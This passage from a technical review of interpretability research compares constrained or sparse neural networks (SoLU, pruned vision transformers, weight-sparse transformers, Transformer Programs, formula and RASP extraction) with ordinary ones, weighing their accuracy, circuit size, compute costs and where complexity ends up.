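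At every learning rate, the neurons that represented features in the resulting networks mostly had a single meaning, and the loss was comparable to that of networks trained the usual way. Each network still had 65 neurons that responded to many features, one more than the 64 input numbers. The researchers could explain most of what these neurons did, which was to adjust the network's confidence in its output, but not why there were 65 instead of 64.

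This is good evidence for premise 4, because the loss, the number of neurons and the computation needed to run the network all stayed about the same. But it is evidence that the networks became more readable, and nobody measured whether they also had shorter descriptions. The readable networks did slightly better than ordinary ones when they had more neurons than features, but slightly worse with 256 to 512 neurons. If a real model has far more features than neurons, giving each feature its own neuron requires a wider layer and more computation, which moves complexity into the network's size.

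Jermyn and colleagues tried to avoid the extra computation of wide layers by making them sparse, with connections fixed at random before training. Even modest sparsity raised the loss so much that a dense layer did better for the same amount of computation. They thought more sophisticated approaches might work. Gao and colleagues used one such approach in their 2025 weight-sparse transformers, choosing during training which connections to keep.

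The other idea, steering training towards single-meaning neurons, ran into trouble with language models. Bricken and colleagues' four-feature example shows why. The loss used to train language models favours a neuron that fires on two features over a neuron that fires on one. Jermyn and colleagues had used squared error, which gives both neurons in this example a loss of exactly 0.5, so training does not favour the mixed one. Their toy tasks were therefore easier cases than language.

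### Good solutions that are hard to reach

The trouble with the biases points to a general objection. A constraint may leave good solutions available and still make them harder for gradient descent to find. Suppose a useful path in a network runs through two connections in a row, with weights *a* and *b*. Its output is *ab*, and the correct output is 1, so the squared error is (1 − *ab*)². The slopes that training follows are

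−2*b*(1 − *ab*) for *a*, and −2*a*(1 − *ab*) for *b*.

If both weights are zero, both slopes are zero too, so training leaves the path switched off even though *a* = *b* = 1 would be perfect. In a dense network, both weights start at small random values, so the slopes are not zero and training can build the path up. A constraint that holds most weights at zero can create many of these dead paths.

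Semenova, Rudin and Parr note that finding the best sparse model can be NP-hard, even for fairly simple types such as decision trees and rule lists. This means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Their theory can indicate that a good simple model probably exists, but the analyst still has to find it.

Decision trees also show that a weak search method can make simple models look less accurate than they can be. In 1984 Breiman and his co-authors published CART, which builds a tree one split at a time without optimising the whole tree. He later gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and took this as a sign that accuracy and simplicity conflict. Rudin argues that he had graded CART, not trees in general. Modern algorithms can find accurate, sparse trees within seconds or minutes, even for large datasets, so at least part of the apparent trade-off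 came from the search method. She doesn't blame him much, since computers in 1984 could not have optimised whole trees.

If a constrained network does worse than an ordinary one, the constraint may have ruled out every good solution, or training may have failed to find one that was still available. A better training procedure could fix only the second problem, and comparing final losses can't show which one occurred.

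### Simpler models on unfamiliar inputs

A simpler model may match the original only on familiar inputs. Friedman and colleagues tested this by simplifying trained networks and comparing the simplified versions with the originals on new kinds of data.

One experiment used small two-layer transformers trained on sequences of matched brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. To close a bracket correctly, the network has to remember the type of the last bracket still open. The original network did this perfectly on bracket patterns like those in training, and almost perfectly on patterns it had never seen. On sequences nested more than ten deep, its accuracy was about 75 per cent.

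The researchers then simplified the second layer, where the network looks back for the matching open bracket, by compressing the numbers it uses for this search from 32 dimensions to as few as four. The simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns but deviated considerably on unseen ones. A researcher who tested only familiar patterns would have concluded that four dimensions were enough. The simplified version seemed to keep coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, but lose finer detail that the original needed for harder cases.

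The same thing happened in somewhat larger models trained on Java to predict the next character of code. Simplified versions of these models agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The worst case was copying a name that had appeared earlier in the program. Simplifying a single attention head cut agreement on these characters to 75 per cent in Java and to as little as 61 per cent in the other languages. Agreement fell less for spaces and keywords, which the model can predict from nearby text. Java functions with deeper nesting showed no clear gap.

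In the bracket task, one simplification had the opposite effect and made the network slightly better than the original on deeply nested sequences. The original layer spreads its attention over several earlier brackets, although nearly all of it goes to one. Forcing all the attention onto that bracket changed almost nothing on the other tests. The researchers think the simplified network did better because the rule "look at exactly one bracket" fits the correct algorithm. By contrast, the two compressions they tried depended on a sample of training data and kept whatever was prominent in it.

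These networks lost parts after training and could not adjust, while a network trained under a constraint learns its own way of doing the task. It could do better or worse than the original on unfamiliar inputs, and the network with single-bracket attention did better. Friedman and colleagues also cite a 2019 finding by Hooker and colleagues that pruning image classifiers mostly harms performance on a small subset of pictures, which tend to be hard for people too. A matched average loss can hide this kind of damage, so tests of a constrained model should also include new kinds of input.

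## Three constrained models and where their complexity went

Three experiments on transformers measured the benefits and drawbacks of sparsity or a similar constraint. In 2022 Anthropic changed the activation function of its language models so that more neurons would have a single meaning. In 2025 OpenAI trained language models with almost all their weights at zero. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, deleted most of the weights of an image classifier after training. This is hardly an interpretability constraint in the usual sense, since the network had already learned its task without it, but it helps separate the effect of having few weights from the effect of training with few weights.

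### Softmax linear units

Many transformers apply a function called GeLU, a smoothed version of ReLU, to each neuron's weighted sum separately. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a function that makes the neurons in a layer compete:

SoLU(*x*) = *x* · softmax(*x*).

Here *x* is the list of the layer's weighted sums. Softmax turns the list into positive fractions that add up to 1, and gives large entries a much larger fraction than small ones. SoLU multiplies each sum by its own fraction, so neuron *i* outputs

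*xᵢ* · exp(*xᵢ*) / (exp(*x*₁) + … + exp(*xₙ*)).

Suppose a layer has four neurons and a feature lies along the first, so the neurons' summed inputs are (4, 0, 0, 0). SoLU returns about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), which leaves the feature almost intact. If the same feature were spread evenly over all four neurons, the inputs would be (2, 2, 2, 2), a vector of the same length, but SoLU would return (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which is only a quarter as long. Spreading a feature over many neurons therefore weakens it, which should push training towards one neuron per feature.

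Models that used SoLU alone performed only as well as ordinary models 30 to 50 per cent smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding an extra layer normalisation straight after SoLU. Layer normalisation subtracts the layer's average activation and divides by the spread, so every list of activations has the same scale. With this step, models from about 10 million to 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary models of 0.95 to 1.05 times their size. Training slowed by less than 1 per cent.

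To test whether SoLU made neurons easier to understand, the researchers trained ordinary and SoLU models at five sizes, from 1 layer to 64, and drew 60 random neurons from each model. Three of the researchers rated the neurons without knowing which model each came from. For each neuron, a rater spent a minute or two skimming about 20 passages in which it had fired strongly, and marked it interpretable if one rule explained at least 80 per cent of the strongest firings. In models of up to 40 layers, the raters marked about 35 per cent of neurons interpretable in the ordinary models and about 60 per cent in the SoLU models.

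At 64 layers the rise was only from 33 to 42 per cent, or about five neurons out of 60. That is roughly one standard error and could easily be chance. The researchers thought neurons in larger models might represent subtler concepts that take longer to recognise. They also rated a 16-layer model that had the extra normalisation but not SoLU. It scored about halfway between the other two 16-layer models, so some of the gain may come from the normalisation.

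A bigger problem is that the raters saw only the strongest activations, and SoLU works by favouring strong, concentrated ones. The test therefore covered the part of the network's activity that the constraint was most likely to make interpretable. Elhage and colleagues later added a note to the paper saying that they had become more pessimistic about this measure and that it was probably not a good guide for experiments on architecture.

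They had already suspected that the repair let features hide. The raters looked at activations before the normalisation, but the next layer receives them afterwards. Working two patterns through a four-neuron layer shows the difference:

| Weighted sums | After SoLU, as the raters saw them | After normalisation, as the next layer receives them |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 4, 0) | (1.96, 0, 1.96, 0) | (1, −1, 1, −1) |
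| (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0.37, 0, 0.37, 0) | (1, −1, 1, −1) |

The second pattern looks negligible to a rater but has the same influence on the next layer as the first. Something similar happens with any input, because the denominator in the SoLU formula is a single number shared by the whole layer, and the normalisation cancels it. Elhage and colleagues point out that a network using *x* · exp(*x*) with no denominator would behave identically. So part of the suppression affected only the numbers that people inspected.

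One of the researchers then examined a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", and sorted around a thousand of its activations by whether they fitted that description. Among weak activations, unrelated ones were much more common after the normalisation than before it. The check was informal and unblinded, though the effect looked too strong to him to be bias.

Without the normalisation, SoLU lost performance. Adding it restored performance with almost no increase in model size or compute. The most likely explanation is that the complexity moved within the model, so that the strong activations became easier to read while the weak ones still carried features spread over several neurons. The evidence is circumstantial, and nobody measured how much of the computation ran through the weak activations. Elhage and colleagues still considered SoLU an improvement because it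 let them understand neurons in early layers that they previously could not, such as three that respond to the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans respectively. But they warned that someone who looked only at the SoLU activations could wrongly believe they understood all the features.

### Vision transformers pruned after training

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. Zhang started with DeiT-III, a vision transformer that sorts photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and pruned it mainly with the Wanda method. For each output of a layer, Wanda deletes the incoming weights with the smallest product of weight size and input activation. Zhang deleted 70 per cent of the weights in some models and 90 per cent in others.

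Pruning lowers accuracy, so researchers usually finetune the model afterwards, training it a little longer with the deleted weights held at zero. Finetuning also changes the model, which makes it hard to tell what pruning did. Zhang therefore used an unpruned copy of the model, finetuned in the same way, as a control.

| | Original | Finetuned, not pruned | 70% pruned, finetuned | 90% pruned, finetuned |
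|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ImageNet | 83.7% | 81.6% | 80.4% | 61.5% |
| Modularity gap of the weights | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| How well single neurons identify a class (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.853 | 0.773 | 0.791 | 0.774 |
| Average circuit, share of the model's nodes | 15.0% | slightly more | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Average circuit, share of the surviving weights | 22.8% | not measured | 24.2% | 24.9% |

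The row on single neurons shows why the control matters. Compared with the original model, the neurons of the 70 per cent pruned model identify classes less well, and a researcher without the control would blame pruning. But finetuning alone did more damage, and pruning undid a little of it. (In a second vision transformer, DeiT-B, pruning made the neurons slightly worse, so even this small recovery is not reliable.)

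The modularity gap measures how well a network's weights split into separate groups. A clustering algorithm divides the units of a layer into groups with strong connections inside each group and weak connections between them. Networks with few connections are easier to split regardless of what they have learned, so Zhang compared each network with shuffled copies that had the same number of zeros in random places. The gap is the difference in modularity between a network and its shuffled copies. Pruning 70 per cent of the weights doubled the gap, and pruning 90 per cent almost quadrupled it. In another comparison, Zhang kept the zeros in place and shuffled only the surviving values. The gap at 70 per cent was then 0.33 instead of 0.54, so most of the added structure came from which weights had survived.

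Zhang then looked for the circuit behind each of 100 classes, using a method adapted from Gao and colleagues. Each circuit has to reproduce the model's decision on whether an image belongs to its class, such as American alligator. The model has 74,160 nodes.

Circuit sizes are only comparable if the circuits copy their models equally well, because a circuit can always be smaller if it is allowed to be less accurate. Simple agreement is a poor measure of this. If a model says "alligator" for only 10 per cent of images, a circuit that always says "not alligator" agrees with it 90 per cent of the time without doing anything. Zhang used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

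κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The useless circuit's chance agreement is also 90 per cent, so its kappa is 0. For each class, Zhang measured the kappa of each model's circuit, then trimmed the other circuits until they only just matched the lowest. For the alligator class, the original model's circuit reached 0.72 and one 90 per cent pruned model's circuit reached 0.68. Trimming the original model's circuit to a kappa of 0.68 reduced it from 16.7 to 15.8 per cent of the nodes.

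The pruned models' circuits contain far fewer weights than the original model's. The original model's average circuit contains 22.8 per cent of all its weights. At 70 per cent pruning, the average circuit contains 24.2 per cent of the remaining weights, which is about 7.3 per cent of the original number, or about a third as many as before pruning. At 90 per cent pruning, it contains about 2.5 per cent of the original number, or about a ninth as many. The circuits shrank because pruning deleted weights throughout the model, and their share of the remaining weights did not fall.

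The pruned models' circuits had slightly more nodes than the original's, an increase of 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points, or about 420 to 620 nodes on top of some 11,100. Part of this came from finetuning, since the control's circuits also grew by 0.24 points, but in a direct comparison the 70 per cent pruned model's circuits were 0.58 points larger than the control's. The circuits of different classes also did not become more separate. At 90 per cent pruning, the nodes common to almost all of them made up a slightly larger share of each circuit.

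Absolute circuit sizes depend a lot on the settings. With a stronger penalty on the number of nodes, the original model's circuits shrank from 20.6 to 7.5 per cent of all nodes in a test on 20 classes. However, none of the alternative settings showed a clear decrease in circuit size with pruning. Pruned models are also more fragile. When Zhang replaced a random tenth of the nodes with their averages, the original kept 76 per cent of its accuracy and the 70 per cent pruned models kept about half. Finding a circuit involves replacing most of the nodes, so this fragility could make the pruned models' circuits look larger than they are. Using activations from other images instead of averages made the difference disappear for the 90 per cent pruned model, but not for the 70 per cent one.

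There is also good evidence that the circuits contain what the model uses to recognise each class. Zhang pruned the original model to 70 per cent without finetuning, then restored only the deleted weights in one class's original circuit. This undid 93 per cent of the total damage to the classes, measured by the probability the model gave the correct class. Restoring the same number of weights in other classes' circuits or among random nodes undid at most 42 per cent. Pruning reduced the model's accuracy on alligators from 92 to 48 per cent, and restoring the alligator circuit returned it to 92.

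With 70 per cent of the weights pruned, accuracy was only 1.2 points below the control, so most of the weights were unnecessary for nearly the same accuracy. If each weight takes 8 bits, the description of the network shrinks by about 59 per cent instead of 70, because it must also include the positions of the surviving weights. By these measures, pruning removed some complexity. But the network is no easier to read, because a reader who studies it node by node has at least as much to study as before. None of the four outcomes quite fits, since in all of them the readable part gets simpler. With 90 per cent pruned, accuracy was 20 points below the control and the circuits still had no fewer nodes.

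### Transformers trained with sparse weights

OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers learned their task under the constraint. Gao and colleagues began with dense models, trained them on Python code, and set all but the largest weights to zero after each step. They kept the same fraction of weights in every matrix and lowered it steadily over the first half of training, to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. They also allowed only about a quarter of the activations at each node location to be nonzero.

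This schedule helps with dead paths, because the models start dense and useful paths can form before most weights are removed. Training also keeps updating every weight, including those at zero, so a deleted weight can return if an update makes it large enough to keep. Many neurons still died, so the researchers usually kept at least four nonzero weights per neuron.

The choice between single and double quotation marks was one of their 20 Python tasks. In another, the model has to continue with `.add` if a variable is a set or `+=` if it is a string. In others it has to choose between `range` and `enumerate` in a loop, decide from a file's name whether to open it for reading or writing, or complete a line that swaps two variables. The target loss for each task's circuit was 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 per cent for the right continuation.

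On average across the tasks, the circuits of a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those of a dense model with the same pretraining loss, measured on ordinary Python code. Making a model sparser at a fixed total size gave smaller circuits but a higher loss. Making it wider, with the number of nonzero weights fixed, gave smaller circuits and a lower loss.

The tokens that were hard for the sparse model were also largely hard for the dense one, and the correlation was about as strong as between two dense models trained from different random starts.

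The clearest example is a circuit with 12 nodes and 9 edges that closes a quotation with the matching type of quotation mark. Its four main components have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues therefore hoped that someone could find such a circuit by following the connections, without knowing the task in advance.

A second circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It has 7 nodes and 4 edges and works in three steps:

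1. The model marks each opening bracket as it reads the text.
2. An attention head averages these marks over all the tokens so far, and the average serves as an estimate of how deeply the list is nested.
3. A second attention head compares the estimate with a threshold, and adds a push towards two closing brackets only if it is high enough.

The model counts brackets by averaging, and Gao and colleagues predicted from this how it could fail. In a simplified version, a nested list with two opening brackets in its first 10 tokens gives an average of 0.2, and a flat list with one gives 0.1. If the nested list runs to 40 tokens, its average drops to 0.05 and the model mistakes it for a flat list. The full model did make this mistake on long lists. It also closed a flat list with two brackets when a code comment earlier in the text contained an unmatched opening bracket. Similarly capable dense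 models also made mistakes on long lists, which suggests that they use a similar method.

This circuit is much more entangled with the rest of the network than the first. Its 6 channels have 283 edges connecting them to the network, and the circuit uses 4 of them. For simplicity, the researchers also left out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which have another 1,217 edges. They thought it would be hard to trace this circuit without knowing the task. Each of the three circuits they studied by hand took about a day, and they had picked the ones that looked simplest.

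The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute for training and use as dense models of comparable ability. Graphics chips get most of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and a matrix with scattered zeros has to go through slower circuits. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations a second with its block multipliers and about 60 trillion with its other circuits. When fewer than 1 per cent of the weights are nonzero, the slower circuits finish sooner because they can skip the zeros. But training still calculates an adjustment for every weight to decide which removed ones should return, which helps it find good connections but adds to the compute. Gao and colleagues think better software could help a lot, but that unstructured sparse models will probably never be as efficient as dense ones.

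*The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a short post from the same project, calls the expense "a terrible cost". It presents sparse weights as a simple way to guarantee that most features don't interact or interfere with each other, and treats having to train a new model as a drawback the team accepted to get clean circuits.

Gao and colleagues also could not keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still lists both this size limit and the compute required as open problems.

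The results for the sparse models are consistent with complexity moving outside the model. These models perform as well as dense models and have smaller circuits, but they need at least a hundred times as much compute. It is harder to say whether total complexity also fell, because the ratio of 16 compares circuits for narrow tasks rather than whole networks. Some complexity also moved to another part of the model. Gao and colleagues added a dense table that raises or lowers each token's probability based on the previous token, so the sparse weights don't have to memorise common pairs. Their vocabulary has 2,048 tokens, so the table has about 4.2 million entries. Each entry is easy to interpret, which makes this relocation harmless, but the table should count towards the model's size.

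### Drori's replication

In February 2026 Jacob Drori, a researcher in Anthropic's fellowship programme, published a replication. He trained sparse and dense models on short children's-style stories and tested them on three English tasks. The models had to choose the right pronoun after a clause such as "when Leo ran home", choose "him" or "her" in sentences with two people, and decide whether a sentence ends in a full stop or a question mark.

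Drori counted nodes, whereas the 16-fold figure counts edges. Zhang's pruned models had circuits with many fewer weights but no fewer nodes, so a 16-fold drop in edges could in principle also come without a drop in nodes. Drori's sparse models had fewer nodes in their circuits on both pronoun tasks, but on the punctuation task only two of them did, and by a smaller margin. The circuits also looked interpretable to him.

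He then checked whether the circuits matched what the models really do. He tested a nonsense version of the first task, in which the right next word is "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. There was no reason for a model to have learned this. Pruning still produced a circuit that got it right more than 95 per cent of the time, with about 30 nodes compared with about 10 for the real task. The search can choose among so many nodes to switch off that some combination will produce almost any answer one asks for.

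Some circuits also worked differently from the model they came from:

- In one circuit for the first task, the original model paid attention mainly to the name, as one would expect, but the pruned circuit paid equal attention to every word. It still worked because the nodes it kept responded only to names.
- One node responded to women's names in the pruned circuit and to men's names in the full model.
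- Another acted as a question detector after pruning, but in the full model its value at the end of a sentence did not show whether the sentence was a question.

A further test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him", meaning Leo. Drori pruned using only sentences with one man and one woman, so a circuit could succeed either by using the first person's gender, which is correct, or by giving the opposite of the second person's gender, which works by coincidence. When both people have the same gender, only the first method works. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81 per cent on those sentences, so it must have been using the first person's gender. Drori repeated the pruning 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs reached a good loss. Many of those 77 found only the second method and got the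 same-gender sentences almost entirely wrong.

He traced some of the trouble to layer normalisation. Switching off most nodes makes the activations smaller, and the final normalisation scales them back up, so a few surviving nodes can have far more influence than they did in the full model. Keeping the normalisation at the full model's scale gave much larger circuits at the same loss, though they still didn't always generalise correctly. Zhang's search for class circuits guarded against this effect, and without that guard the pruned vision models' circuits could look smaller than the original model's.

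Drori said his results are evidence against the pruning method but not much evidence about whether training with sparse weights is promising. They do weaken support for the 16-fold figure, because it depends on that method. Gao and colleagues replaced deleted nodes with their averages, whereas Drori set them to zero. Setting them to zero usually gave smaller circuits, but he came to think it was probably less faithful. He proposed fixing the pruning method, then checking again whether sparse models have smaller circuits.

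### Explaining one weight at a time

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, from July 2026, describes a way to test sparse models without extracting a circuit. The researchers switched off a single weight in the full model and recorded where in a large text the model's predictions changed. A language model looked at the affected places and wrote up to 100 short Python functions, each a guess at when the weight matters. For one weight in OpenAI's model, the best guess was that it matters on the words "import" and "from".

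To score a guess, the researchers deleted the weight everywhere and restored it only where the function predicted it mattered, which should recover most of the lost performance if the guess is good. They then restored the weight only where the function predicted it did not matter, which should recover almost nothing. They counted a weight as interpretable if the first test recovered at least 75 per cent of the lost performance, the second recovered at most 25 per cent, and the function selected no more than half of the text. The last condition rules out guesses such as "everywhere".

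They sampled nonzero weights from four models: a sparse model from Gao and colleagues, Drori's sparse model, its dense counterpart, and Pythia-70m, a small dense model trained on general text.

| Model | Interpretable on the text used for guessing | Interpretable on new text | Interpretable reliably, over ten new texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
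| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The gap between sparse and dense models widened as the test got stricter. In the dense models, many guesses had succeeded only because of the particular text used to test them. Changing the language model that wrote the guesses shifted the four models' percentages by as much as about 30 points, but their ranking stayed the same.

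The study removes only one weight at a time, so a lucky combination of deletions can't produce its results, and Drori's main objection doesn't apply. It is therefore better evidence than circuit size that sparse training makes a network more readable. That readability is still limited, because a function describes when a weight matters but not what it computes. A function can also use only the nearby tokens, so it can't express an idea such as "this phrase refers to a person". About 85 per cent of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's model had no reliable description, though some of them may have had simple roles that the functions couldn't express. These results don't show whether the sparse model's total complexity is lower.

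A neuron's incoming weights can also have more specific meanings than the neuron itself. One neuron in OpenAI's model responds to numbers, but its nine incoming weights have separate descriptions, some for single digits and others for two-digit or three-digit numbers. The label "numbers" alone therefore leaves out part of how the neuron works.

### Pruning a finished model and training a sparse one

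Zeroing most of the weights gave smaller circuits in Gao and colleagues' experiment but not in Zhang's. The two experiments differ in several ways, any of which could matter, so the results may not contradict each other.

| | Pruned vision transformers | Weight-sparse transformers |
|---|---|---|
| When the weights went to zero | After training | Gradually, usually over the first half of training |
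| Training under the constraint | Two passes through the data, with the deleted weights fixed | Most of the training run, with deleted weights able to return |
| Share of weights left | 30% or 10% | Down to about 0.1% |
| What a circuit has to do | Recognise one class of photograph | Choose between two continuations of a piece of code |

Zhang suspects that the results differ because of when sparsity was imposed. Sparse training can organise a computation around the available connections, while pruning removes weights from a computation that dense training has already arranged. Wanda also ranks weights without regard to class, so it does nothing to encourage separate circuits for separate classes. This explanation is plausible but untested, and the two studies also differ in their models' sparsity and tasks. A vision model may need many more nodes to decide on a class than a language model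 needs to choose between two quotation marks.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, tried something in between. They left the training of a dense model alone and rewrote each of its weight matrices *W* as an approximate product of two sparse ones,

*W* ≈ *AB*.

Each column of *A* and the matching row of *B* form a new unit, which reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. This can save many connections. If 100 inputs all affect 100 outputs through one common signal, *W* has 10,000 nonzero entries, and no pruning method can delete most of them without damage. The product *AB* needs only one unit, with 100 connections in and 100 out.

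The circuits that Yan and colleagues found this way in GPT-2 and in Qwen models of up to 27 billion parameters usually had fewer connections than those found with other methods of splitting up a dense model, when the rewritten models had almost the same loss. Fitting the new matrices took less than 1 per cent of the text that those methods needed. So a dense model can contain sparse structure that isn't visible in its own neurons and that pruning its original weights won't find. However, the researchers changed only one matrix at a time in every model except the smallest, GPT-2 Small. In that model they replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices, and had to retrain the remaining values to keep errors from building up.

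This makes it harder to say what sparse training adds. It may lead the network to a simpler computation, or to much the same computation laid out so that its units match the model's own neurons. The long-list attack worked on both sparse and dense models, which is some evidence for the second possibility. Gao and colleagues found a little more evidence by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned maps between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's "type of quotation mark" signal from double to single and translated the change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. They call these results preliminary.

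As a cleaner test, Zhang proposes training the same vision transformer with sparse weights from the start and measuring its circuits in the same way. If the circuits had clearly fewer nodes at the same accuracy, the timing of the constraint would explain most of the difference between the two studies. If they didn't, the small circuits in the language models would probably be due more to the narrow tasks or to how the researchers extracted them.

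## Where readable models match ordinary ones and where they fall short

A network with sparse weights or softmax linear units is still a large set of numbers, though some parts are easier to interpret. Stricter constraints allow only networks that a computer can automatically rewrite as a program or formula. These constraints barely reduce performance on some tasks but ruin it on others.

### Transformers that convert into Python

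In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) trained transformers that can be converted exactly into Python code. Each component reads a few chosen variables, such as the current letter or its position in the text, and writes one new variable to its own slot in a shared list of numbers. In an ordinary transformer, every component adds its output to the whole list.

An attention head in such a network picks three variables. It compares one variable of the current token (the query) with a second variable of the other tokens (the key), then copies a third variable (the value) from the token that matches. A small table lists the one key value that each query value matches. If several tokens match, the head uses the nearest. If none match, it uses a marker at the start of the sequence.

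One test task shows how two heads can work together. The input alternates letters and numbers and ends in a letter, and the network must output the number that followed that letter earlier.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | a | 1 | b | 2 | a |
| Written by the first head (the previous token) | start | a | 1 | b | 2 |

The last token is "a". The second head finds "a" at position 2 in the bottom row and copies the token there, which is 1. The trained network learned this method and got every test sequence right.

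Other components count matching tokens or combine two variables with a lookup table. If each variable has eight possible values, the table has 64 rows.

These choices are discrete, so gradient descent cannot adjust them directly. The researchers instead trained a probability for every option. They drew samples with a method that has a usable gradient and slowly made the choices more decisive. Finally, they kept the most probable option for each choice and translated the result into Python.

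With eight-valued variables, a head of this kind takes 36 bits to describe, 24 for the matching table (8 × 3) and 12 for picking three variables out of sixteen. An ordinary head has thousands of weights. But the network's last step is still an ordinary weighted sum, with a weight for each pairing of a variable's value with a possible answer. The best sorting network has roughly 1,800 of these weights, which a reader also has to understand.

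Friedman and colleagues tested seven algorithmic tasks, with sequences of up to 16 tokens for the bracket tasks and 8 for the rest. The last column gives the length of the Python program after a tool removed unneeded code.

| Task | Tokens correct | Lines of Python |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse a string | 99.8% | 713 |
| Count how often each token occurs | 100% | 160 |
| Count how many distinct tokens occur equally often | 98.4% | 423 |
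| Sort a string | 99.8% | 635 |
| List the distinct tokens by frequency | 75.7% | 666 |
| Check nested brackets, one type | 99.3% | 892 |
| Check nested brackets, two types | 99.1% | 733 |

The programs are much longer than they need to be. Sorting and reversing both have solutions with two layers and one attention head per layer, but the best trained networks had three layers with eight heads each. In one sorting program, a head checks for a 1 near the beginning and a 4 further along, and finding the number makes the network more likely to output it there. This works on short strings because only a few answers are plausible at each position. A reader can follow every line of the program without finding a general method of sorting.

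Ordinary transformers did better on most of these tasks, but not on the two counting tasks, perhaps because the constrained networks had counting built in. When the researchers raised the maximum length and the vocabulary from 8 to 16, both kinds of network got worse, but the constrained ones got much worse. In the hardest setting, the constrained networks were more than 50 percentage points behind.

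The researchers wrote a program that obeys all the restrictions and correctly reverses strings of any length, so the constraint had not ruled out good solutions. But networks trained from random starting values on strings of up to 16 tokens got only about 24 per cent of tokens right. When the researchers set the attention heads and the lookup table's input variables by hand and trained the rest, two of three runs reached 99.9 per cent and the third reached 81. When they let training choose the variables for even one of the two attention heads, accuracy fell to between 14 and 44 per cent. So most of the gap on this task came from the difficulty of finding a solution, as it did with decision trees before modern algorithms.

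The researchers also tried a looser rule that let each query value match several key values. The resulting programs performed similarly but were harder to understand, a small example of how equally good networks can differ in readability.

On ordinary text, the constrained networks seemed to do better:

| Task | Words alone | Ordinary transformer | Transformer Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find names of people, places and organisations (F1 score) | 66.2 | 70.5 | 76.1 |
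| Sort questions into six topics (accuracy) | 74.8% | 88.6% | 85.6% |
| Positive or negative film review | 77.8% | 77.2% | 77.9% |
| Objective or subjective sentence | 92.6% | 92.3% | 93.0% |
| Sort news sentences into four topics | 89.6% | 91.7% | 90.8% |

The first column of results comes from methods that ignore word order. The ordinary transformer did no better than these methods on film reviews and subjective sentences, so it was easy to match there. Context helped it most on the questions, where it beat the word-only methods by nearly 14 points and the constrained network fell furthest behind. The researchers trained small transformers from scratch on ready-made word vectors, so the comparison does not extend to large language models.

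The code for finding names is fairly simple. One head copies a variable from the previous word, and if that word is a preposition such as "at", the network becomes more likely to label the current word a place. But the program also needs a dictionary that describes each of 10,000 words with four variables, each with 32 possible values. That takes 20 bits a word, or 200,000 bits in total. Most of the network's information about names is probably in this dictionary, and rewriting the code would not shorten it much.

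### Extracting formulas

In 2025 Lai-Dang, Kang and Son published Adaptive Transformer Programs, which kept the separate slots but changed the attention heads and the training procedure. They reported a smaller gap with ordinary transformers on the same kinds of tasks.

*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the categories in the slots with numbers. In its Discrete Transformer, attention heads only copy numbers from one position to another, and small networks with two inputs do all the arithmetic. After training, the researchers check whether each head follows a simple pattern, such as always copying the previous number, and use a search program to look for a formula that fits each small network.

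One task is to output 1 if exactly one of the last two bits is 1. The extracted code was untidy, with coefficients such as 3.57 and −0.41, and two heads both copied the previous bit. Multiplying everything out gives, up to rounding,

*y* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 2*x*₁*x*₂,

which is an exact formula for this task.

Programs extracted from the Discrete Transformer were fully accurate on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers. They were 99 per cent accurate at adding binary numbers and 98 per cent accurate at checking brackets, but failed on "div_3", at 67 per cent, and "magnetic", at 2 per cent. An earlier method that extracts programs from recurrent networks was fully accurate on 21 of the same 24. The Discrete Transformer also handled five tasks with continuous quantities, such as the height of a falling object. The earlier method could not do these.

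These scores come from tasks chosen to suit the method. The researchers left out tasks whose rules the formula search cannot express, such as recognising palindromes. They also say that a network built this way may need more layers for longer sequences if the answer depends on many positions at once.

Making the networks larger than necessary did not hurt accuracy, but it produced longer programs in which several heads did the same job. A mild penalty on the output weights removed much of this redundancy with little loss of accuracy. This removed complexity only on a very small scale, since the extra lines had contributed nothing.

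### Short programs inside ordinary transformers

If a short rule solves a task, an ordinary network might learn it without any constraint. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* by extracting programs from small transformers trained in the normal way.

The researchers first translate the whole network into a program. Each route that information about tokens or positions can take through the attention heads becomes a variable. The translation is exact if a fixed linear step can replace each layer normalisation, which they found is usually possible for networks that work on inputs longer than those in training. But the number of routes grows exponentially with depth. A one-layer network trained to find the most frequent character in a string became a program of 56 lines, while a four-layer network trained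 on the same task became one of 16,201,616 lines.

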